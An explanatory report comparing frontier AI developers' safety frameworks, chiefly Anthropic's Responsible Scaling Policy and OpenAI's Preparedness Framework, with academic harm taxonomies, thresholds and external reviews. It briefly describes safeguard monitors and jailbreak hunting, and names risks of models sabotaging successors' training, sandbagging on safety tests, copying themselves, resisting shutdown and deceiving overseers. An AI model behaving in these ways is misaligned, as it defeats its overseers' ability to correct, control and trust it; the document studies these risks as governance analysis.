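# The published safety and responsibility frameworks of frontier AI developers, and how they map onto academic taxonomies

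## What AI developers publish, and what a taxonomy of harms is

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will find and manage severe risks from its frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its the Frontier Safety Framework. These documents usually list a few dangerous things a model might become able to do, describe tests for those abilities, and set out the measures the company promises to take if a model has them.

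Academic researchers approach the same subject differently, by building taxonomies, which are classifications with defined categories. These taxonomies classify the harms that AI systems cause or may cause and the measures against them. They can cover discrimination, fraud and loss of privacy as well as weapons.

### The documents, and who has to follow them

Developers publish several other kinds of document besides frameworks, and readers often mix them up.

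| Document | What it is for | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety framework | A plan for finding and managing severe risks from the most capable models | The developer |
| Usage policy | Rules on what people may and may not do with the models | Customers and users |
| Behaviour specification | A description of how the developer wants its models to behave | The developer's own staff, who train and test models against it |
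| System card | Test results and safeguards for one model, published with it | Nobody: it is a record |
| Periodic risk report | The developer's assessment, at intervals, of the risk from its models taken together | Nobody: it is a record, though a framework may oblige the developer to issue it |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, treats frameworks, usage policies, behaviour specifications and system cards as tools for managing risk. Anthropic's current framework provides for periodic risk reports, a newer kind of document.

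The consequences of breaking a document's rules depend on who has to follow them. A customer who ignores a usage policy can lose access, and companies frequently close accounts they find being used for crime. A developer that ignores its own framework has mostly risked bad publicity, although California and the European Union have begun to attach legal duties to these frameworks.

A company can forbid fraud in its usage policy without setting a fraud threshold in its framework. It will then act against a fraudster, but it has not promised to hold back a model because the model is good at fraud. Someone who reads only the framework will therefore underestimate how many harms the company deals with, and someone who reads only the usage policy will overestimate how many of them could delay a release.

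### From one framework to twelve

METR, a research nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, introduced the idea in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic published the first framework on 19 September 2023. OpenAI followed with a trial version in December, and Google DeepMind published its framework on 17 May 2024. These dates come from *Silent Revision* (2026), for which Zhu collected the public versions of the frameworks to see how developers change them.

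Four days after Google DeepMind's document appeared, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit. Three companies had already published frameworks on their own, and the commitments made this something like an industry norm. TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* lists nine American companies, with the rest from Canada, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China. The most demanding part concerned thresholds. According to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, each company agreed to publish a framework stating the point at which it would consider a risk "intolerable" and how it would stay below that point. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if its safeguards could not keep the risk below the threshold. The UK government added that the companies would take input from governments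 and AI safety institutes when setting these thresholds.

The companies had until the next summit, in France in early 2025, to publish the details. Judged by the number of frameworks published, the deadline worked. Naver and Magic published in the summer of 2024. Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI (with a draft), Cohere and NVIDIA followed between 3 and 17 February 2025, around the time of the Paris summit, bringing the total to twelve developers.

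Four more companies have joined the commitments since Seoul, and eight of the now twenty signatories are not on the list of publishers. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published no such policy by late 2025: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Of the other two, IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

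Twelve still looks like the right count in autumn 2026, though "at least twelve" is safer. Zhu's collection runs to July 2026 and covers the same twelve developers, but Zhu set out to track revisions, not to find new publishers. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades nine leading companies, also supports the count. As of that summer, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had no published framework, and the institute was urging Mistral to publish a full one.

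The number of framework versions has grown faster than the number of developers publishing them. Seven of the twelve developers have revised their framework at least once, and Anthropic's is in its ninth version. These revisions make frameworks harder to compare. For example, the overview table that Bengio and colleagues published in February 2026 describes version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced on 24 February. If a comparison doesn't name the versions it covers, readers can't easily check it or tell when it is out of date.

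### Hazard, harm, risk and safeguard

In a house with a toddler, the boiling water in a kettle on the kitchen counter is a hazard, meaning something that can cause harm. The harm is the scald. Risk combines how likely a scald is with how bad it would be, so it is high while the cord dangles over the edge and close to zero when the child is at a grandparent's house, even though the water is just as hot. A safeguard is anything that lowers the likelihood of a scald, such as pushing the kettle to the back of the counter, or the damage, such as holding a burnt hand under cold water.

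A model's ability to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen is a hazard, and the harm would be people falling ill. The risk also depends on how many people would try, whether they could get the materials, and whether the developer's filters would stop them. Some safeguards are therefore put in place outside the AI company. Bengio and colleagues give the example of controls on the reagents an attacker would have to buy. They recommend thinking of such measures as layers, because none is reliable alone but one may hold if another fails.

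Company documents rarely keep these words apart. METR's summary of what the frameworks cover lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, "loss of control" and "unlawful discrimination at scale" as risk domains. The first is a type of weapon, the second is an event and the third is a harm. Mixing them causes no problems within a single framework, where everyone knows what the company means, but it makes the entries hard to match to an academic classification.

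### Capability thresholds and uplift

A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a framework requires new safeguards. To set one, a developer starts with a threat model, which is a plausible way the AI system could lead to a catastrophe, such as by helping a small group make a biological weapon. The developer then works out what the model would have to be able to do for this to happen, writes that down as the threshold, and designs tests for it. If a model reaches the threshold, the safeguards must be in place before the developer goes ahead.

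Bengio and colleagues call such promises "if-then commitments". In their example, if a model can meaningfully help novices create and deploy CBRN weapons, then the developer introduces stronger security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks. Developers most often guard against biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

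Test results are not always clear. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each put stronger safeguards on new models because their testing could not rule out that the models might help someone make a biological weapon, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) reported in an update to the first *International AI Safety Report*. All three acted without proof that a model had crossed the threshold. A framework that required such proof would work quite differently, even if its threshold had the same wording.

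A threshold measures the hazard, not how much risk remains once safeguards are in place. Frameworks therefore commonly call for two assessments, one of the model's abilities before any safeguards and one of the remaining risk afterwards.

Many thresholds are based on uplift, the extra help a model gives someone towards a harmful end compared with what they could do without it. In a made-up example, 2 in 100 novices could complete a dangerous laboratory procedure using a search engine and textbooks, and 6 in 100 could do it if they also had the model. The uplift is four percentage points, or a threefold increase in the success rate. Researchers can estimate uplift by comparing a group given the model with a group given only ordinary tools, as Anthropic did in trials of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

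Developers interpret "without it" differently. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021. Other developers consider marginal risk, the amount a new model adds to what existing models and other technologies already make possible. Their baseline rises whenever anyone releases a stronger model, so every company could truthfully report a small uplift for each release while the help available to a would-be attacker kept growing. A fixed baseline avoids this problem, but it credits a new model with help that people could get elsewhere.

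*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (July 2026) argues that companies set their thresholds ad hoc and with little justification, and points out that one company's safeguards do less good if its competitors lack comparable ones. Bengio and colleagues add that frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical limits on risk that are normal in aviation and nuclear power. Readers often have to infer a company's risk tolerance, the most risk it is willing to accept, from what it does.

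They regard the frameworks as the most detailed form of voluntary risk management that AI companies currently use, but consider their effectiveness uncertain because most are recent, little information is public, and no standard external audit exists. They also observe that developers concentrate on a subset of risks and give less emphasis to unlawful surveillance and non-consensual intimate imagery.

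### What makes a taxonomy useful

A taxonomy helps people make that last observation. Its categories weren't drawn up to suit a particular company, so a reader can go down the list and see which ones a framework doesn't cover. Bengio and colleagues also describe using a taxonomy as a starting point for identifying a system's risks.

A taxonomy also gives the same risk a common name across frameworks. The automation of AI research appears as "AI self-improvement" in OpenAI's framework, "machine learning R&D" in Google DeepMind's, "automated AI R&D" in Amazon's, and as part of "advanced autonomy" in Microsoft's. A reader who searched for only one of these phrases might conclude that the other three companies had overlooked the subject. Grouping all four under one category lets readers compare what the companies promise about it.

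The categories in a taxonomy should not overlap. Suppose an AI agent breaks into another company's server while carrying out a harmless task. A taxonomy with one category for cyberattacks and another for loss of control could put this event in either, because the first category describes what happened and the second describes why. To avoid this, a taxonomy can sort by one principle at a time or use a separate scale for each principle.

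The categories should also cover the whole field, which depends on the scope the makers intended. The *International AI Safety Report* sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as effects on jobs. The 2026 edition deals only with risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and it leaves out bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition discussed. An "other" category guarantees that every entry fits somewhere, but the taxonomy has still failed if half the entries end up there.

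Last, two people who apply the categories separately should get the same result. Researchers who sort texts in this way, known as coders, often measure their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than luck. Because alpha corrects for luck, it can be low even when coders agree on most decisions. In one of Zhu's checks, two sets of codes matched on 93 per cent of the decisions about whether a change to a framework was material, but alpha was 0.43. About 93 per cent of the changes in that batch were material, and two coders who each ticked "material" that often at random would agree about 87 per cent of the time.

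In another check, Zhu had two language models recode a sample of fifty items using Zhu's instructions. They matched Zhu's codes almost perfectly on whether a change was material, with alphas of 0.94 and 1.00. On whether the company had announced the change, partially announced it or kept silent, the alphas were only 0.59 and 0.60, below the 0.667 that Krippendorff requires even for tentative conclusions. Nearly all the disagreements were between "announced" and "partially announced". When Zhu merged those two categories, simple agreement rose from 76 to 94 per cent. Zhu was the only human coder, so the figures are weak evidence of how consistently people would apply the categories. But finer categories, while they give a reader more information, are generally harder to apply consistently, and this limits how reliable a mapping between company documents and a taxonomy can be.

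Companies and academics also differ in how they choose which harms to cover. A developer writing a framework picks a few extremely severe outcomes and works back to the abilities that would make them possible, while academics collect and sort the full range of harms that people have reported or foreseen. A list built only from past incidents would leave out an AI-assisted pandemic, since nobody has recorded one. Starting from pandemics, however, gives a company no reason to consider faked nude pictures of a schoolgirl, which harm one person at a time. Comparing the two approaches means working out what each group catches that the other misses, and how much of the apparent gap is only a difference in vocabulary.

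## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is the oldest frontier safety framework, and many companies modelled theirs on it. Until February 2026, its central commitment was that Anthropic would stop work if its safeguards fell behind its models. Anthropic has withdrawn that commitment and now commits mainly to keeping its existing safeguards and publishing its plans and risk assessments.

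### AI Safety Levels and the promise to stop

In versions 1.0 to 2.2 of the policy, Anthropic sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each stricter than the last. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic named the safeguards it would need at each new level of capability. If it couldn't put them in place before its models reached that level, it would pause development and deployment.

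ASL-3, the highest level Anthropic has put into practice, consists of a Security Standard, meant to stop thieves from copying a model's weights, and a Deployment Standard, meant to stop customers from misusing the model through Anthropic's own services. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model.

On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) describes the safeguards it was planning for ASL-3 in October 2024. The general public would get the model with its standard safeguards, and only partners vetted by Anthropic could have them adjusted. Classifiers, which are models trained to recognise harmful text, would check each request, such as one for help growing a dangerous pathogen, and then check the answer while the model was still writing it. Slower monitors would review the conversation afterwards, with one model scanning for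 anything suspicious and a stronger one examining what it finds. Anthropic would also look for jailbreaks, which are tricks that get around the safeguards, and retrain its classifiers against them. To protect the model's weights, it planned to require more than one person's approval for access and to plant fake weights as bait for intruders.

The thresholds became more specific over time. In version 2.1, Anthropic added one for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop CBRN weapons. It also split its threshold for AI research and development (AI R&D) in two. A model would reach AI R&D-4 if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and AI R&D-5 if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress. If a model reached AI R&D-4, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" that identified the main risks from models pursuing their own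 goals and explained how the company had dealt with them.

After the first year, Anthropic published a list of cases in which it had broken the letter of these rules. One round of tests finished three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, which could make a model look weaker than it was. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. Version 2.0 of the policy allowed six months between tests instead of three.

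Anthropic's promise to pause training always had an exception. The first version of the policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, states that the ASL system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fall behind. But Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. Version 2.0 made the exception much wider. Williams and Freund point out in a footnote that it applied if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic could then lower its own safeguards while pressing the US government to act.

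### The rewrite of February 2026

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the AI R&D-4 threshold, but said that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and involved more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later it published version 3.0 of the policy, which no longer contains that threshold.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from its recommendations for the whole industry, which describe what it believes would keep catastrophic risk reliably low. One recommendation is RAND Security Level 4, a standard designed to protect model weights against theft by states. Another is that a developer whose model passes certain thresholds should give a "strong argument" that the model doesn't make a catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic says it will "strive to advance" these recommendations,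 but it has not promised to follow them if other developers don't.

Its own commitments are more modest:

- For chemical and biological weapons, it will keep at least its ASL-3 protections.
- For "high-stakes sabotage", a new risk domain, it will describe its models' capabilities and how it monitors them. The worry is that a model with extensive access to sensitive assets could interfere with the way Anthropic trains or deploys its successors.
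- For automated AI R&D, it will pursue the relevant goals in a new document called the Frontier Safety Roadmap.

The last of these is a big change. The old policy would have required Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risk to an acceptable level if a model could replace a junior researcher. If a model doubles the pace of AI progress, the new policy requires Anthropic to work towards goals that it set for itself and can revise.

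Anthropic also removed radiological and nuclear weapons and references to cyber operations from the policy, without explaining why. Its usage policy and constitution cover a much wider range of harms.

The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic calls them "ambitious but achievable" and accepts that missing them would "reflect poorly" on it, but they are not hard commitments. One goal, archived in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), was to find jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons classifiers at least as well as the combined participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. The target date was 1 January 2027, and in February 2026 Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" of meeting it.

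Anthropic declared the goal complete on 6 October 2026, nearly three months early, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September. The goal is better than most that companies publish because it has a deadline and a test that Anthropic could have failed. However, Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result itself.

**Risk Reports.** Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal model that poses significantly more risk than the public ones. Unlike a system card, the report also estimates the overall and marginal risk and gives Anthropic's reasons for going ahead. If Anthropic goes ahead partly because the marginal risk is small, the report must be approved by its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company.

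**External review.** Version 3.0 required an outside party to review a Risk Report only if Anthropic had significantly redacted the report and the model was "highly capable", meaning that it could replace big, leading research groups or make them much faster, in fields where fast progress could threaten international security. A third party also checks every year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures, but Anthropic could pass that check while running a large risk.

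**Competitors.** If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor's safeguards work better than its own, it will make a significant effort to match them, provided the cost is comparable. Williams and Freund point out that under the old policy, Anthropic started from strict safeguards and could relax them if others were lax. Now it starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if others do so or if it has a clear lead. If three equally advanced companies all had this rule and none had Level 4 security, none would have to strengthen its safeguards first.

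### Changes since the rewrite

| Version | Effective date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First AI Safety Levels and promise to pause |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Six months between tests; wider exception for competitors' conduct |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New CBRN threshold; AI R&D threshold split in two |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated or state-compromised insiders |
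| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Complete rewrite |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer AI R&D threshold; explicit freedom to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | The Trust can request external review and approves the choice of reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons; refined rules for updates between Risk Reports |

Version 3.2 matters most for oversight, because it lets the Trust request an external review of a report at any time, though it doesn't require the Trust to do so. Previously, the Trust had to wait for a heavily redacted report on an extraordinarily capable model.

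Anthropic had issued version 3.4 by July 2026. Its *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists two policy changes that do not appear in the company's summaries of versions 3.1 to 3.3. One concerns the dates that a report covers, and the other concerns the scope and transparency of redactions. Both may have been introduced in version 3.4.

### The dispute over the pause

Anthropic's main defence is that one company can't keep the world safe by pausing alone. It argues that if it paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense with competitors "blazing ahead".

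Its other argument is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive to interpret ambiguous evidence as showing that a model hadn't crossed a threshold. Declaring that it had could cost the company a great deal of money or even force it to stop. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, adds that some of the strictest security standards aren't currently achievable, so Anthropic couldn't keep a promise to meet them.

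Critics mostly accept that the competitive pressure is real, but they object that people had relied on the promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the newsletter writer thezvi credits Anthropic with announcing the change before it broke the old rule, but argues that it still broke its word and has made future coordination between companies and governments harder. In a second post on the rewrite, thezvi argues that if Anthropic's recommendations describe what the industry must do to keep the risk low, then Anthropic is, by its own account, not doing enough if it does less.

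Anthropic could argue, with some justification, that the old promise was weaker than people thought. The exception for competitors' conduct was in the text from 2024, and Anthropic never clearly defined the ASL-4 standards it was supposed to meet next. But a company that knows the public has misread its promise can correct the misreading, and Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to do so.

Their first reaction was "rather negative", but it softened as they studied the text. Of the three options they compare, they think the best was for Anthropic to drop the promise openly and replace it. Keeping the promise and pausing would have meant falling behind. Anthropic could also have kept the promise and used the exception, but that would have tempted it to argue that each new model added little risk. They also note that the existing safeguards stayed in force.

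They still worry that a Risk Report that finds the danger unacceptable but justifies going ahead won't get the same reaction as a pause, which would have strongly signaled that Anthropic considered the danger serious. Other companies may also copy the retreat without the transparency. They argue that if Anthropic thinks only regulation can solve the collective problem, it should push for regulation harder than it has. They add that it could have made easy promises that don't depend on anyone else, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals.

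The case for honesty seems right, but it doesn't show how much Anthropic gave up. Before February 2026, Anthropic would have had to invoke an exception to go ahead without adequate safeguards. Now going ahead is the default, and the Risk Reports have to serve much of the purpose that the promise used to serve.

### The August 2026 Risk Report

On 14 August, Anthropic published its report for the period up to 15 July. It raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models acting on goals their developers didn't intend) in high-stakes settings from very low in February to low. It also disclosed Model 2, an internal model it did not plan to release.

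The report also contained an embarrassing admission. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company had left its biological weapons classifiers off for a stream of contractor conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. These classifiers are central to the ASL-3 protections that Anthropic has promised to keep whatever its competitors do. The reporting system deserves credit for making the gap public, although the gap had lasted eleven months.

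Two METR reviews show how much an external review depends on its terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact their review, but redacted nothing. METR had far more access when it reviewed the section on automated R&D, though Anthropic also made far more redactions. Neither review came from the Trust's new power. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi writes that the Trust had not requested a review, and finds it odd that Anthropic still leaves cyberattacks out of its core threat models.

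### Doubling the pace of AI progress

The automated R&D threshold is the best test of how the new policy works, because Anthropic came so close to it in 2026. In version 3.0, a model reaches the threshold if it can "compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers noticed that this could mean AI doubles either how much each researcher gets done or the overall rate at which models improve. Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it meant the rate of improvement.

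Researchers' productivity and the rate of AI progress can increase by very different amounts. If AI let every researcher write code twice as fast but experiments still had to wait for the same computers, coding productivity would double, while the models might improve only slightly faster than before. In informal polls and interviews in 2026, Anthropic staff using its most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The measured rate of improvement had roughly doubled. If the threshold is read as referring to productivity, Anthropic would have been well past it, provided the staff estimates were roughly right.

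METR (2026) reviewed the R&D section of Anthropic's February report and judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey had too small a sample and its questions were too coarse. METR's earlier research had also shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys.

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of 2. Anthropic was less certain in the version it gave METR. The commentary *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

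METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". No one can measure the pace of AI research precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the public wording made the result sound like a pass when the true value was about as likely to be above two as below it.

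In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold by then. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

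In a longer study published the same day, METR spent about 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff to find out whether Anthropic was speeding up and how much of any speedup was due to AI. One main piece of evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into a single score. Since October 2025 the score had been rising at about 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

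According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone who looked only at the public models could see a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. The steeper trend is clear once the unreleased models are included, so a framework that counted only released models would have missed it.

A faster trend isn't enough to cross the threshold, since AI has to be the cause. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the explanation. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, with the total speed-up somewhere between 1.3 and 3 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) A simple way to combine the two figures is:

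speed-up from AI = 1 + AI's share × (total speed-up − 1)

With a total speed-up of 2 and a share of 0.8, the result is 1.8, which is under the threshold. At the ends of METR's range, it is about 1.2 and 2.6. The formula is a simplification because it treats AI's contribution as separate from other improvements, although the two also multiply each other. Even so, this rough calculation shows that the evidence is consistent with a result on either side of the threshold.

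The comparison period also matters. Anthropic's wording refers to progress from 2018 to 2024, while METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. If models were already improving faster in 2025 than in earlier years, the same recent pace would be a larger speedup relative to Anthropic's older baseline. However, METR's finding concerns well-specified tasks, which are easier to measure than the "aggregate AI capabilities" in Anthropic's definition. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read her colleagues' report alongside the policy, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

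Outsiders can't see enough of the evidence to settle the matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk and to say where they depended on redacted material. It also warned that much of this material had several plausible interpretations.

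Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that explaining the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. This concern is reasonable, and it also suits Anthropic's commercial interests. McCandlish acknowledged that the material was commercially sensitive and promised that Anthropic would publish its own account of where it stood against the policy.

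On 19 November, the day Anthropic went public, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the company had activated part of its RSP. The automated R&D provisions are the most likely part, given METR's findings two weeks earlier.

Anthropic has handled uncertainty in different ways. In 2025 it strengthened its safeguards against biological weapons because it couldn't rule out that a new model was dangerous. In August 2026 it couldn't rule out that AI had doubled its pace of progress, but it reported that the speedup was still below a factor of 2. A rule that applies when a company can't rule out a danger will take effect earlier than one that applies when the company's best estimate passes a threshold. With estimates this uncertain, the difference could be many months.

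### The delay and the 14-day wait

On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company was slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then develop more advanced AI first. But he thinks developers need to slow down enough to get through the current period safely, and he proposes legislation that would include limits on the speed of recursive self-improvement.

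Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the longest and most expensive stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Amodei said that no safety incident caused the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* reports that the company used the time to fix more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems. It also moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety, security and compliance, and began training sensitive models on isolated computers to make their weights harder to steal. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that smaller-scale research continued, which will make up some of the lost time.

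These measures fit Anthropic's plan to have better protection against theft and closer monitoring of its own AI development in place by the time it reached the R&D threshold. The policy didn't require Anthropic to delay training, but the company chose to, under the freedom to pause that it had spelled out in version 3.1.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter, points out that Anthropic had already disclosed the delay on 26 October. In the prospectus for its share offering, the company told investors that it had recently postponed pretraining a new base model for more than a month to protect its weights better. The newsletter complains that nobody outside Anthropic can check the original start date or see when training begins. It still accepts that there was some delay, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That risk makes the prospectus better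 evidence than the essay that the delay happened, though outsiders can learn little from it about how much the delay cost.

The 14-day wait applies after Anthropic trains any model that advances the frontier. During the wait, Anthropic won't use the model for research aimed at making later models more capable. Research on alignment, security and safety is exempt, and Anthropic currently decides which projects qualify. Outside evaluators working inside the company could check these decisions. Anthropic has begun to let them in, but thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that they aren't getting the full employee-like access Anthropic had promised.

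A 14-day wait would take up between a quarter and a half of the time between Anthropic's recent models, although researchers could keep using the previous model in the meantime. Anthropic finished training Models 2, 3 and 4 in July, August to September, and September to October respectively, so they came roughly one or two months apart. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. At Anthropic's recent speed, the next model would then often be finished before its predecessor could help to build it.

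## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI tracks three kinds of dangerous ability in its models and sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches High, and if a model reaches Critical, it also needs safeguards during development.

OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in December 2023 and version 2, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), on 15 April 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI placed a model at the Critical level for the first time and released it two days later.

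### Five tests for a risk

The three Tracked Categories are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To join them, a risk has to pass five tests:

- Plausible: someone can trace a causal path from the model's ability to the harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the ability.
- Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
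- Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with existing tools such as those of 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm at once, or nobody could feasibly repair it.

Together, the tests exclude far more harms than the severity test does alone. Faked nude pictures fail on severity. Online fraud might pass on severity if judged by its total losses, but criminals were already committing it on a huge scale in 2021. Biased hiring does its damage gradually, and employers and courts can correct some of it. OpenAI deals with many such harms elsewhere, but they can't become Tracked Categories unless OpenAI changes the tests or the harms change.

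Failing the measurability test doesn't make a risk any smaller. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons out of the tracked list in version 2, partly because it can't fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. They became a Research Category, which OpenAI studies without setting High and Critical thresholds for it. The other four Research Categories are:

- long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction
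- autonomous replication and adaptation, which includes surviving, copying itself and resisting shutdown
- sandbagging, which means underperforming on safety tests
- undermining safeguards, for example by deceiving the people or models that oversee it.

Sandbagging is awkward to leave untracked, because a model that does it could make every other test result look safer than it should. OpenAI plans to respond to sandbagging by finding a test that overcomes it, or else by assuming a conservative upper bound on the model's capabilities.

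AI self-improvement passed OpenAI's tests for tracked risks less directly than the other two did, because faster research does not itself kill anyone. OpenAI is concerned that new abilities could arrive faster than people can understand or control them, and that nobody could then undo the damage. The tests therefore leave OpenAI considerable room to decide which indirect routes to catastrophe it finds convincing.

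### Why persuasion left

The 2023 edition of the Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion as a risk, but version 2 dropped it. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says OpenAI will instead handle the risk through its Model Spec, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into influence operations. It also argues that many of the problems around persuasion need solutions from society as a whole.

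OpenAI wrote that persuasion didn't fit its criteria but didn't say which ones persuasion failed. The most likely are severity and immediacy. If a model helped shift a million voters' opinions over a year, researchers would struggle to prove that the model caused the shift, and they couldn't measure the harm in deaths.

*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, accepts that society has to respond to AI persuasion but argues that this doesn't get OpenAI "off the hook". Its author had considered the inclusion of persuasion one of the best things about the first edition, because other companies' frameworks lacked it. The commentary's better point is that persuasion isn't even a Research Category. OpenAI created that list for risks that fail the five tests for tracking, such as nuclear weapons. Failing the tests therefore explains why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion,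 but not why it left persuasion off the list of risks to study.

OpenAI has since covered part of the subject again in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which includes harmful manipulation. The company published the framework in May 2026 to show how it meets Californian and European legal requirements.

### High and Critical

A High capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, while a Critical capability creates a new route to such harm, with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, for example, a model is High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It is Critical if, given only a broad goal, it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets".

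| Tracked Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices meaningful help in making a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a threat from start to finish without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of significant flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack |
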